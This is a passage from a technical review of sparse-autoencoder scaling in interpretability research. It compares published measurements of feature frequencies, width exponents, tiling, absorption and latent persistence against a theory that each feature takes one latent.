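The first column supports the idea behind the tiling exponent, that dimension controls how fast extra latents help. It doesn't test the formulas $2/d$ and $4/d$, because the regression fits a straight line in $d$. If the exponent were exactly proportional to $1/d$, a straight line would explain about 95% of the variance between $d = 7$ and $d = 16$, and it would fit many other decreasing functions about as well.

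The second column is weaker evidence for a floor than it may seem. Even if the error follows $A n^{-\beta}$ with no floor, stronger bending raises $A$ and therefore the error at every width, including the largest. Zaher and colleagues call the error at the largest width a stand-in for the floor and don't equate it with the limit at infinite width.

The design also lets each manifold use all 32 active latents. In a language model, dozens of features share the active latents on each input, so a single feature manifold would have far fewer. The experiment therefore better models a layer whose activations as a whole form one smooth manifold, as Zaher and colleagues describe them, than a layer whose activations are a sum of separate features, as in the allocation theory.

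### Do autoencoders learn common features first?

The one-latent theory predicts that an autoencoder with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most frequent features. The most systematic test of this prediction is in an appendix by Peng and colleagues. Each of their artificial inputs combines exactly eight features out of 4,096, in 512 dimensions, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A second version of the data has 1,024 families, each with one parent feature and two child features. They tested five frequency exponents from 0.8 to 2.4 and trained TopK autoencoders of six widths, from 128 latents up to the full number of features. They also used nine values of $k$ and three random seeds, for 468 training runs in total, each on about a billion examples.

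Peng and colleagues measured how far down the frequency ranking an autoencoder gets before it misses more than a tenth of the features. They also checked whether the latents of a small autoencoder have counterparts in every larger one. With an exponent of 1.6 and the correct $k$ of 8, 94% to 96% of latents had counterparts that fired on the same inputs. For the families, the share was 92% to 99%. The one-latent theory predicts this pattern, in which a wider autoencoder keeps the old features and adds rarer ones. Far fewer latents had such counterparts when $k$ was much too small.

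The result depends on fairly easy conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) represented 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input. The features' frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and were given the correct average number of active latents. A TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. In every case, the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

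The order of learning was roughly as predicted, but the number of features learned was far too low, and the loss did not match the prediction either. The most frequent 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature occurrences in this data, and the most frequent 8% account for about 55%. By the tail-mass formula, the TopK autoencoder should have explained about 99% of the variance, but all four types of autoencoder explained about 71%.

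Overlap between features probably explains both errors. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1. With 20 features active, these overlaps give an absent feature a random score of around 0.45, compared with about 1 for a present feature. With thousands of absent features, some will score higher than present ones, and the encoder will activate the wrong latents even when their directions are correct. An autoencoder can also lower its error with directions that match no single feature. In this experiment, the loss carried almost no information about how many features the autoencoder had found.

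*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can occur only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like law with $s = 0.5$. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

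None of the five autoencoder types recovered the features cleanly. Each latent's F1 score measures how well its firing matches the presence of the closest feature. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best type reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them.

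Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the shortfall to the missing latents. When an autoencoder is too narrow, mixing several features in one latent lowers its squared error. The one-latent theory assumes that such mixing does not occur.

The benchmark also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one after another, had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. When the experimenters represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these autoencoders' reconstruction error fell further, but so did their match to the features. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input alone, matched the features best but had a comparatively high reconstruction error.

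A smaller experiment casts doubt on the assumption that training finds the best dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) examines when nested features merge into a single latent, as the theory of absorption predicts for the optimum. In 200 training runs, no autoencoder merged the features and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs cover only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may behave differently.

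### Firing rates and features that autoencoders fail to learn

Work on training dynamics suggests why rare features are hard to learn. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) controlled how often latents fire by adjusting their offsets during training. They found that a latent learns a feature reliably only if its firing rate falls within a band that depends on the feature's frequency $f$. In their theory, the band runs from about $f$ up to the smaller of $\sqrt{f}$ and $f$ times the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a given number of dimensions, the band narrows as the number of features grows.

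For a feature that occurs once in a million inputs, $\sqrt{f}$ is 0.1%, so a latent that fires on 1% of inputs would be too active to learn it. The average latent in a TopK autoencoder fires on a fraction $k/N$ of inputs. Widening the autoencoder lowers this rate, which could help it learn rarer features. This would explain the order of learning differently from the allocation theory, but it is speculative because all features in the main experiment of Chen and colleagues were equally common. The experiment shows that a particular firing rate suits a particular feature frequency, but not what happens when common and rare features compete.

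*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism of a related test with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contained three features and half contained 20, and each feature was present in about 9% of inputs. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 20$ recovered 98% of the features, while one with $k = 30$ recovered only 24%. The number of discovered features can therefore depend heavily on $k$ with the data and width fixed, which none of the formulas for $D(N)$ allows.

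The training method also affects recovery. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 known features into five groups by frequency. Two common remedies for inactive latents, restarting them and adding an auxiliary loss, improved recovery even among the rare features. The paper's own training method did better than both in all five groups.

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) built a dictionary of 1,024 features that share a common component, which let them control how similar the features' directions were. All types of autoencoder worked reasonably well when the directions were independent, but TopK autoencoders lost over 95% of their latents when the directions were very similar. This is an extreme case, and they deliberately left out the auxiliary loss that TopK autoencoders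 normally use to keep latents active.

Dead latents affect the width exponent only if their share changes with width. If the number of living latents grew as $N^{0.9}$, for example, a true exponent of 0.20 would appear as 0.18.

### The missing test of $a = s - 1$

No published experiment appears to have fixed $s$, trained sparse autoencoders at many widths and compared the exponent of their loss with $s - 1$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) come closest in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, but they used a different kind of autoencoder. It takes a list of 1,000 feature strengths directly as input, compresses it into between 10 and 100 dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct it. They varied the frequency exponent and measured how the loss falls with the number of dimensions.

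Weight decay determined how many features the model kept. When the model kept roughly one feature per dimension, the loss matched the summed frequency of the dropped features, and its exponent was close to $s - 1$. When it kept nearly all features and let them overlap, the exponent was close to 1 for a wide range of $s$ and rose to about $2(s-1)$ for large $s$. Liu and colleagues attribute the exponent of 1 to geometry, because the squared overlap of many directions in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$.

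The first case confirms the tail-sum calculation in a trained network. The second shows that overlap between features can completely override the effect of their frequencies. This second result doesn't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders, where the number of dimensions stays fixed as the width grows. There is then no reason to expect the error from overlap to fall as $1/N$, and it might act more like a floor.

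| Experiment | Feature frequencies | Sizes compared | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Power law, several $s$ | 10 to 100 dimensions | Loss exponent |
| Peng and colleagues | Power law, five values of $s$ | Six widths | Features recovered, persistence |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Even on a logarithmic scale | One width | Features recovered, explained variance |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Power law, $s = 0.5$ | One width | Match with features, explained variance |
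| Chen and colleagues | All equal | One width per setting | Features recovered |

The simulations by Peng and colleagues already contain most of what a direct test requires. They draw features in sets of eight, with weights that follow a power law. The frequencies of single features follow the same power law, except among the few most common features. Because every input has exactly eight features, a limit of $k = 8$ active latents doesn't distort the scaling curve. The appendix reports which features the autoencoders recovered, but it doesn't report width exponents.

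Anyone who fitted a plain power law to the losses would probably reject the theory even if it were exactly right, because the list of features is finite. The formula for a list of $M = 4{,}096$ features predicts these slopes:

| $s$ | $s - 1$ | Predicted slope from 128 to 256 latents | Predicted slope from 1,024 to 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
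| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 1.86 |

The distortion is worst for small exponents, which are the ones that matter for language models. Lengthening the feature list reduces the distortion only slowly. With $s = 1.2$, a million features and 4,096 latents, the expected slope is still 0.30 instead of 0.20. A proper test would therefore compare the measured loss at each width with the exact tail sum for the feature list used.

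The experiment could start with orthogonal features of equal magnitude, as many dimensions as features, and a $k$ that matches the data. The derivation should hold here, so a mismatch would mean that training fails to find the best dictionary. Reducing the number of dimensions step by step would then show how much overlap it takes for the exponent to depart from $s - 1$. At each step, a second autoencoder could use the true directions of the $N$ most common features as a fixed decoder and train only its encoder. If both autoencoders had a loss above the tail sum, the problem would lie in detecting features, whereas if only the ordinary one did, the problem would lie in learning their directions.

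Training autoencoders for five values of $s$, seven widths up to 4,096 latents and three seeds would take at most about 35 hours on one high-end GPU, since a SynthSAEBench autoencoder of the largest width trains in 15 to 20 minutes. Using more features would slow this down, because the benchmark's software generates 300,000 examples per second with the standard 16,384 features but only 7,000 with a million.

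The same set-up could test the rest of the theory. Letting magnitude fall with rank would test $a = s + t - 1$, and training with several values of $k$ would show whether the exponent rises with $k$ as it does for GPT-4. Replacing the most common feature with a hollow sphere would show whether the autoencoder uses latents to tile the sphere instead of learning rare features.

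## Measuring feature frequencies in trained autoencoders

If each feature takes one latent, the width exponent is $a = s - 1$, so the exponents fitted with a floor, 0.16 to 0.49, imply an $s$ between 1.16 and 1.49. For a language model, researchers can estimate $s$ only indirectly, from how often latents fire, which concepts have a latent, or how language models improve with size.

### Sorting latents by how often they fire

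The most direct method is to run an autoencoder over a large amount of text, count how often each latent fires and sort the latents by that count. If latents and features correspond one to one, a plot of log frequency against log rank is a straight line with slope $-s$.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured feature frequencies in autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the log-log slope of frequency against rank was −0.74 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They mistakenly read these slopes as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. They define $\alpha$ by $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$ and $\alpha$ is −0.26 and −0.43, respectively. In the notation used here, $s$ is 0.74 and 0.57.

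The error affects whether manifolds are predicted to take over an autoencoder's latents. This happens when the tiling exponent $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ any manifold with $\beta$ below 0.5 would take over, while with a negative $\alpha$ none would.

An $s$ below 1 is also a problem for the one-latent theory. The tail mass is then finite only if the number of features is finite, and in that case the log-log loss curve steepens as width increases. With $s = 0.74$ and about 4 million features, the slope is 0.08 at 16,384 latents and 0.18 at 131,072. With $s = 0.57$ and about 2.2 million features, it is 0.06 and 0.18 at the same widths. Measured curves, such as the one for Llama-3.1 8B, flatten instead.

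*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) finds the same dividing line in a simpler setting, where a model with $N$ random features predicts each word from the one before it. The scaling law takes a different form for word-frequency exponents below, at and above 1. When the exponent is 1 and $N$ is a fixed fraction of the vocabulary size, the loss still depends on the vocabulary size.

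### Steeper slopes in other autoencoders

Some autoencoders give an $s$ below 1, but Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found an $s$ of about 1.0 in OpenAI's open autoencoders for activations the size of GPT-2 small's. The paper fitted firing rates proportional to $1/(i + 6.8)^{s}$, where the offset of 6.8 flattens the curve for the first few dozen latents. The fit was very close between ranks 100 and 20,000, but the rarest latents fired less often than the formula predicts.

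Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. The slopes in the middle of the curve were between −1.00 and −1.20, and the frequencies again dropped sharply in the tail. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, also found roughly Zipfian statistics in autoencoders trained on text-search models.

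Estimates of $s$ from firing rates range from 0.57 to 1.20, and both extremes come from Gemma 2 models. The layers differ, but so do the autoencoders' activation rules and training, so the slope depends partly on the autoencoder.

Some of this influence is visible in the latents that fire most often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the most frequently firing latent in each of many autoencoders. The median firing rate of these latents was at least 99% across JumpReLU autoencoders and about 60% across TopK autoencoders. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders, which use a separate switch to turn latents on. Starting the fit at rank 100 avoids much of this problem, but not necessarily all of it.

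TopK also fixes the average firing rate at $k/N$, so doubling the width $N$ at constant $k$ halves that rate regardless of the data. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1 8B with $k = 50$, shows the expected shift towards lower rates at larger widths. Peng and colleagues found that wider autoencoders have about as many common latents as narrow ones, plus a longer tail of rare latents. The one-latent theory predicts this pattern, but Peng and colleagues caution that the fixed average partly produces it.

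### The missing tail

The largest gap in this method is that it can't measure features beyond rank $N$, because they have no latents. The exponent $a$ depends on those features, so anyone using these slopes has to assume that the line continues beyond that rank. The sharp drop among the rarest latents suggests that it may not.

Ayonrinde attributes the drop to training. A latent that rarely fires receives few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that if frequencies fall as $i^{-s}$, ordinary gradient descent needs at least $K^s$ times as long for the slowest of $K$ features as for the fastest. With 16,384 features and $s = 1$, that is at least 16,384 times as long. Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, so some of their rare latents may have been far from fully trained. If the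 drop instead reflects the features' true frequencies, the features beyond rank $N$ are rarer than the fitted line implies, and $a$ should be larger than $s - 1$.

### Absorption, splitting and tiling

Latents also differ from features in ways that flatten the curve. Absorption lowers the firing rates of broad latents, which tend to fire often. It would have to reduce firing rates at rank 100 about eightfold relative to those at rank 10,000 to turn a true $s$ of 1.18 into a measured 0.74. A measured 0.57 would require a seventeenfold reduction.

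Absorption alone seems unlikely to account for that. *C²R* (2026) compares absorption with frequency for the 26 first-letter features in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. More frequent letters had slightly more absorption, with a rank correlation of 0.40, while absorption rates for rare letters such as Q, J and X were below 0.1. The trend is in the expected direction but weak, and it comes from an autoencoder trained with a method meant to reduce absorption.

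Splitting and tiling can have a much larger effect. If a feature is present on 1% of tokens and ten latents share those tokens equally, with only one firing on each, then each latent fires on 0.1% of tokens. The feature then appears in the ranking as ten rarer ones.

The allocation theory for manifolds makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that every feature is a manifold, that $s = 1.18$, and that one latent at a time is active on each manifold. Feature $i$ gets $n_i = (D/i)^{\gamma}$ latents, where $\gamma = s/(1+\beta)$, and each of them fires at a rate proportional to

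$$\frac{p_i}{n_i} \propto i^{-(s-\gamma)}$$

The common features lose the most because they have the most latents. Sorting all the latents by rate then gives a slope for any range of ranks. The results below use $\beta = 0.7$, chosen to match the narrower Gemma Scope autoencoder.

| Width $N$ | Features discovered | Latents on the most common feature | Calculated slope, ranks 100 to 10,000 | Measured slope |
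|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5,300 | 390 | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| 32,768 | 10,500 | 620 | −0.60 | −0.57 |

The calculation reproduces the flatter slope of the wider autoencoder without further adjustment. It also gives a steeper tail, with a slope of about −1.5 from rank 10,000 to the last latent of the narrower autoencoder. Yet the width exponent of the loss would approach 0.18 for both autoencoders, because $s - 1$ is smaller than $\beta$.

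This is only an illustration, but it shows that a firing-rate slope below 1 is compatible with an $s$ above 1. Two measured slopes can't confirm a model with two exponents, and it is a strong assumption that hundreds of latents share one feature, especially since tiling stopped early on synthetic spheres of varying radius. The range of ranks also matters, since ranks 100 to 10,000 cover 60% of the narrower autoencoder's latents but only 30% of the wider one's.

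### Weighting firing by magnitude

Firing rates also don't measure how strongly features are present. If squared magnitude falls with rank as $i^{-t}$, the theory predicts $a = s + t - 1$, so it is better to sort latents by their average squared activation over all inputs than by firing rate. When decoder directions have length 1, this average estimates $p_i m_i^2$, the error from leaving a feature out.

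Peter and Søgaard measured this quantity for the same three autoencoders and found slopes of −1.03 to −1.27, which imply a width exponent between 0.03 and 0.27. A straight line explained 74% to 86% of the variance, a worse fit than for frequency, and the tail again fell faster than the line.

They also tested the two rankings by keeping only the top latents of a trained autoencoder. At every size, keeping the latents with the largest squared activations gave a lower reconstruction error than keeping the ones that fired most often. This supports the use of $p_i m_i^2$ in the theory, although deleting latents from a trained autoencoder isn't the same as training a smaller one.

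### Which concepts have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues started from known concepts, which avoided the problem of matching latents to features. They chose 100 to 200 chemical elements, and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods, all with one-word names that have few other meanings. They counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

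To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the team gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude explained each latent based on the text that activates it, and a human judged whether the explanation specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest autoencoder the team found latents for only about 60% of them.

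Frequent concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have a latent. In all three autoencoders, the probability rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at a threshold frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Nominal width | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million |
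| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, $N$, the three curves roughly coincided. The threshold therefore falls approximately as $1/N$.

In the one-latent theory, the rarest feature with a latent is the $N$-th most frequent, and its frequency is proportional to $N^{-s}$. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ therefore implies that $s$ is close to 1 and $a$ is close to 0. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a connection to Zipf's law.

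Tiling does not change the conclusion about $a$. At the best division of latents, the next latent lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, including on a feature that has none yet. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to the slope of the loss curve:

$$p_{\text{threshold}} \propto -\frac{dL}{dN} \propto N^{-(1+a)}$$

This holds whether $s - 1$ or $\beta$ sets the exponent, as long as magnitudes don't vary systematically with frequency. The test therefore measures $1 + a$, which equals $s$ only when $s - 1$ is smaller than $\beta$.

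The result isn't precise enough to rule out the exponent measured for GPT-4. The number of live latents grew by a factor of 11.4 from the smallest autoencoder to the largest. With $a = 0.18$, the threshold would fall by a factor of 17.7 over that range, so the rescaled curves would be misaligned by a factor of 1.55. With so few concepts in each category, a shift of that size could easily go unnoticed in curves that "approximately" overlap. With $a = 0.49$, the curves would be misaligned by a factor of 3.3, which would be harder to miss.

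The exponent also depends on whether width is measured in live latents or all latents. Nominal width grew by a factor of 32 while the threshold fell by a factor of about 11, which gives an exponent of 0.70 instead of 1. Live latents suit the theory better because dead ones reconstruct nothing, but published loss curves usually use nominal width.

Limited training data could produce a similar threshold. An autoencoder needs a certain number of examples of a concept to learn it. If the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents, the threshold from data alone also falls as about $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length of the largest autoencoder to fit a compute budget, so limited data may have contributed.

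The concepts are also an unusual sample. How often a city's name appears is a poor measure of how often its latent should fire, because the latent may also respond to descriptions of the city or to its name in other languages. This extra firing would not change the estimate if it raised all frequencies by the same factor. An autoencoder can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent, for example by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The test then counts the concept as missing, even though the lack of a dedicated latent may add little error.

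### Borrowing exponents from language models

A third estimate of $s$ does not use an autoencoder. If the features in a language model's activations are the skills and facts that the quantization model calls quanta, then we can estimate $s - 1$ as the exponent of the power law by which language models' loss falls as their parameter count grows.

Language-model exponents range from 0.07, in OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, to 0.34, in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Part of the difference arises because the formula fitted in the Chinchilla study includes a floor and OpenAI's does not. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.34 with autoencoder exponents fitted with a floor, and 0.07 with those fitted without one.

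The later figures for Pythia (0.083) and for the reanalysed Chinchilla models (0.35) barely change the range. The method remains speculative. Besides equating quanta with features, it assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and that a single layer's activations contain the whole range of quanta in the right proportions. The losses also differ, because a language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, whereas an autoencoder's squared error gives more weight to features with large magnitudes. If the language model's exponent comes from superposition or from the dimension of the data, it can't be used to infer feature frequencies.

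Two attempts to measure the frequencies behind this argument directly gave similar exponents. Michaud and colleagues' token groups for a Pythia model gave an exponent of about 1.24, though some of the curves didn't look like clean power laws. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well language models recall facts, counted 65,026 concepts in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex and found an exponent of 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.30. The Pythia figure is uncertain by at least 0.2, so a difference of only 0.01 is mostly luck, although *Predictable Confabulations* calls the agreement strikingly close.

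The OpenAlex frequencies also don't follow a single power law. The local exponent rises from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics. If feature frequencies in activations followed the same pattern, the loss curve would steepen as the autoencoder reached rarer features.

### Comparing the estimates with the measured exponent

The table lists each estimate next to the width exponent for the same model or the closest available one. The Gemma figures come from Zaher and colleagues.

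| Evidence | $s$ | $s - 1$ | Measured $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates, Gemma Scope | 0.57 to 0.74 | −0.43 to −0.26 | 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor, 0.12 to 0.23 without |
| Firing rates, Gemma 2 2B, TopK | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0 to 0.20 | as above |
| Squared activations, Gemma 2 2B, TopK | 1.03 to 1.27 (for $s + t$) | 0.03 to 0.27 (for $s + t - 1$) | as above |
| Firing rates, GPT-2 small | about 1.0 | about 0 | about 0.26 |
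| Concepts with a latent, Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1 | about 0 | none published |
| Language-model exponents | 1.07 to 1.34 | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.49 with a floor, 0.1 to 0.26 without, across models |

Excluding the Gemma Scope slopes, the estimates of $s$ range from 1.0 to about 1.3. These values are compatible with most width exponents fitted without a floor and with GPT-4's 0.18, but are too low for the exponents of 0.38 to 0.49 fitted with a floor for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Those fits are sensitive to the height of the floor, so the mismatch could come from errors in the measured exponents as easily as from errors in the frequencies.

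The mismatch is clearest for GPT-2 small, because the firing rates and the width exponent both come from OpenAI's work on that model. With $s = 1$, a finite list of $M$ features gives an autoencoder of width $N$ a slope of $1/\ln(M/N)$, which equals 0.26 when $M$ is 47 times $N$. The slope would then rise to 0.32 if the width doubled, so a few wider autoencoders could test whether a finite list explains the mismatch.

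Comparing whole curves would be more informative than comparing exponents. Researchers could take the widest autoencoder available for a layer, sort its latents by average squared activation and add up the values beyond rank $N$. If the one-latent theory holds, this sum plus the widest autoencoder's own error should match the loss of an autoencoder trained with only $N$ latents. This test would not require fitting a power law or assuming a floor, but $k$ would have to be large enough not to limit either autoencoder.

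## Whether wider autoencoders find new features or divide old ones

A wider autoencoder may discover new features, or it may use its extra latents to tile manifolds that a narrower one already covered. The loss curve alone cannot distinguish these cases, but training autoencoders of several widths on the same data and comparing their latents can help. The number of discovered features, $D(N)$, should grow in proportion to the number of latents, $N$, if new latents mostly represent new features, and more slowly if they mostly tile manifolds already covered.

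### Latents that persist at larger widths

Peng and colleagues made the widest-ranging comparison, using TopK autoencoders at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. Their data were text embeddings, one vector per text, whereas most published scaling curves come from per-token activations. They used about 90 million texts and two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

Two latents match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46°). Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close. Each latent can match only one latent in the other autoencoder. A latent is persistent if it has a match in every wider autoencoder. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted in all five wider autoencoders.

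In the main series, $k$ rose from 32 to 128 as width increased. To control for this, Peng and colleagues retrained three of the narrower autoencoders with $k = 128$ and compared them with the same wider ones.

| Persistent latents | Width 512 | Width 4,096 | Width 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original $k$ (32, 32, 64) | 303 (59%) | 2,974 (73%) | 15,881 (48%) |
| Gemini, $k = 128$ | 221 (43%) | 2,405 (59%) | 12,893 (39%) |
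| Nemotron, original $k$ (32, 32, 64) | 259 (51%) | 2,841 (69%) | 12,750 (39%) |
| Nemotron, $k = 128$ | 210 (41%) | 2,607 (64%) | 13,609 (42%) |

The share drops at a width of 32,768, although latents at that width need matches in only two wider autoencoders. Random variation in training could explain most of the drop. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini autoencoders with a different random seed, 92% of directions matched at a width of 512 and 87% at 4,096, but only 54% at 32,768. At 32,768, a latent was almost as likely to lack a match in the retrained autoencoder of the same width as in the wider ones.

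At a width of 512, by contrast, 92% of directions matched across seeds but only 59% persisted, so wider autoencoders replace many of these latents. Peng and colleagues suggest that the replaced latents are mixtures of correlated features. For example, one latent at a width of 4,096 responds to the word "transform", to the Transformers franchise and to electrical transformers, while the autoencoder with 131,072 latents has a separate latent for each. Such a split adds to $D(N)$ because features that shared a latent now have their own.

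Persistent latents also tend to be more common. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent had a 0.80 to 0.92 probability of being strongly active on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. The one-latent theory predicts this, but tiling would also produce rare latents. If one latent at a time is active on each manifold, a latent on a manifold with $n$ latents fires about $n^\beta$ times as often as the latent for the rarest discovered feature. With 1,000 latents and $\beta = 0.18$, that is only 3.5 times.

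### Why persistent directions do not rule out tiling

A latent that helps tile a simple manifold would usually pass the cosine test. If 24 latents evenly cover a circle, every point on it lies within 7.5° of one of them, so any direction from a coarser tiling has a close match in the finer one. The finer latents fire on narrower arcs, but you can't tell this from their directions.

Activations are more informative. Where tiling dominates, the number of latents on each manifold grows in proportion to $N$, so widening an autoencoder from 4,096 to 131,072 latents would shrink each latent's patch of a curve to 1/32 of its original length. Even if an old and a new patch had the same centre, the correlation between the two latents' activations would be below 0.3.

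Peng and colleagues also matched latents by activation, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. They found that 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at a width of 4,096. Wider autoencoders therefore did not finely subdivide most of what these latents represent.

This is only moderate evidence against the tiling regime, because ordinary features also persist in that regime. In the simulated example with a single manifold, $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ordinary features would take up about 42% of the latents at a width of 4,096. The test also follows the latents of the narrower autoencoder, so it shows little about what the 127,000 additional latents do.

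### Changing the training data

If autoencoders find the most common features in their data, two autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on the full collection, on the datasets built from Wikipedia, on the other datasets, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched in each pair, and latents that were common in both sets of texts were much more likely to match.

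The baseline was principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%. This baseline is easy to beat, because components with similar variances can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. Agreement between seeds, a stricter standard, was 87% at 4,096 latents and 54% at 32,768. The choice of texts therefore probably changes a good part of the dictionary, though many latents remain.

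### Parents that vanish and return

Feature splitting makes discovered features harder to count, because a wider autoencoder may gain latents for child features but lose the latent for their parent. To track both parents and children, Peng and colleagues used English words labelled by their first one or two letters, cities labelled by continent and country, and organisms labelled by taxonomic rank. For each label, they picked the latent that predicted it best and computed that latent's F1 score on held-out examples. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

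Some parent latents disappeared at intermediate widths. With 512 latents, the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups. Those groups now had separate latents, whose directions included part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, the autoencoder had both a general "a" latent, which fired on 93% to 100% of the words in each group, and separate latents for the two-letter prefixes.

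The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the narrower autoencoders 128 active latents, as many as the widest ones had. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a $k$. However, they retrained only the widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, not 2,048, where the "a" latent had lost most of its words. Given Dorrell's proof, parents may also not return in autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

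Raising $k$ in the narrower autoencoders thus preserved parents but reduced persistence in five of the six comparisons in the table. This may be because a narrow dictionary has latents for only a few of the features in each text. When it must activate 128 latents, it may use the surplus for directions that lower the error without matching any feature.

### Counting new latents by stitching autoencoders together

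In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wider autoencoder's latents carry new information. They trained eight ReLU autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on per-token activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then inserted individual latents from a wider autoencoder into a narrower one and measured how each one changed the reconstruction error.

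The effect of inserting a latent depended on how closely it resembled its nearest neighbour in the narrower autoencoder. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.7, insertion usually reduced the error, so the latent supplied information that the narrower autoencoder lacked. Above 0.7, insertion usually increased the error, because the stitched autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues call the two groups novel latents and reconstruction latents.

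Of the 1,536 latents in the next autoencoder, 657 were novel relative to the one with 768. The wider autoencoder had 768 additional latents, so about 86% of the added capacity went to new directions. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the narrower autoencoder had no equivalent. Inserting all 657 into the narrower autoencoder reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Training the wider autoencoder reduced the error by 18%, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement, although the autoencoder with the inserted latents also has more latents active on each input.

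Some of the 657 may be due to chance. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 6% of latents had no match above 0.7, even though neither autoencoder had extra capacity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an aggregate figure like this does not show what information the unstable latents carry.

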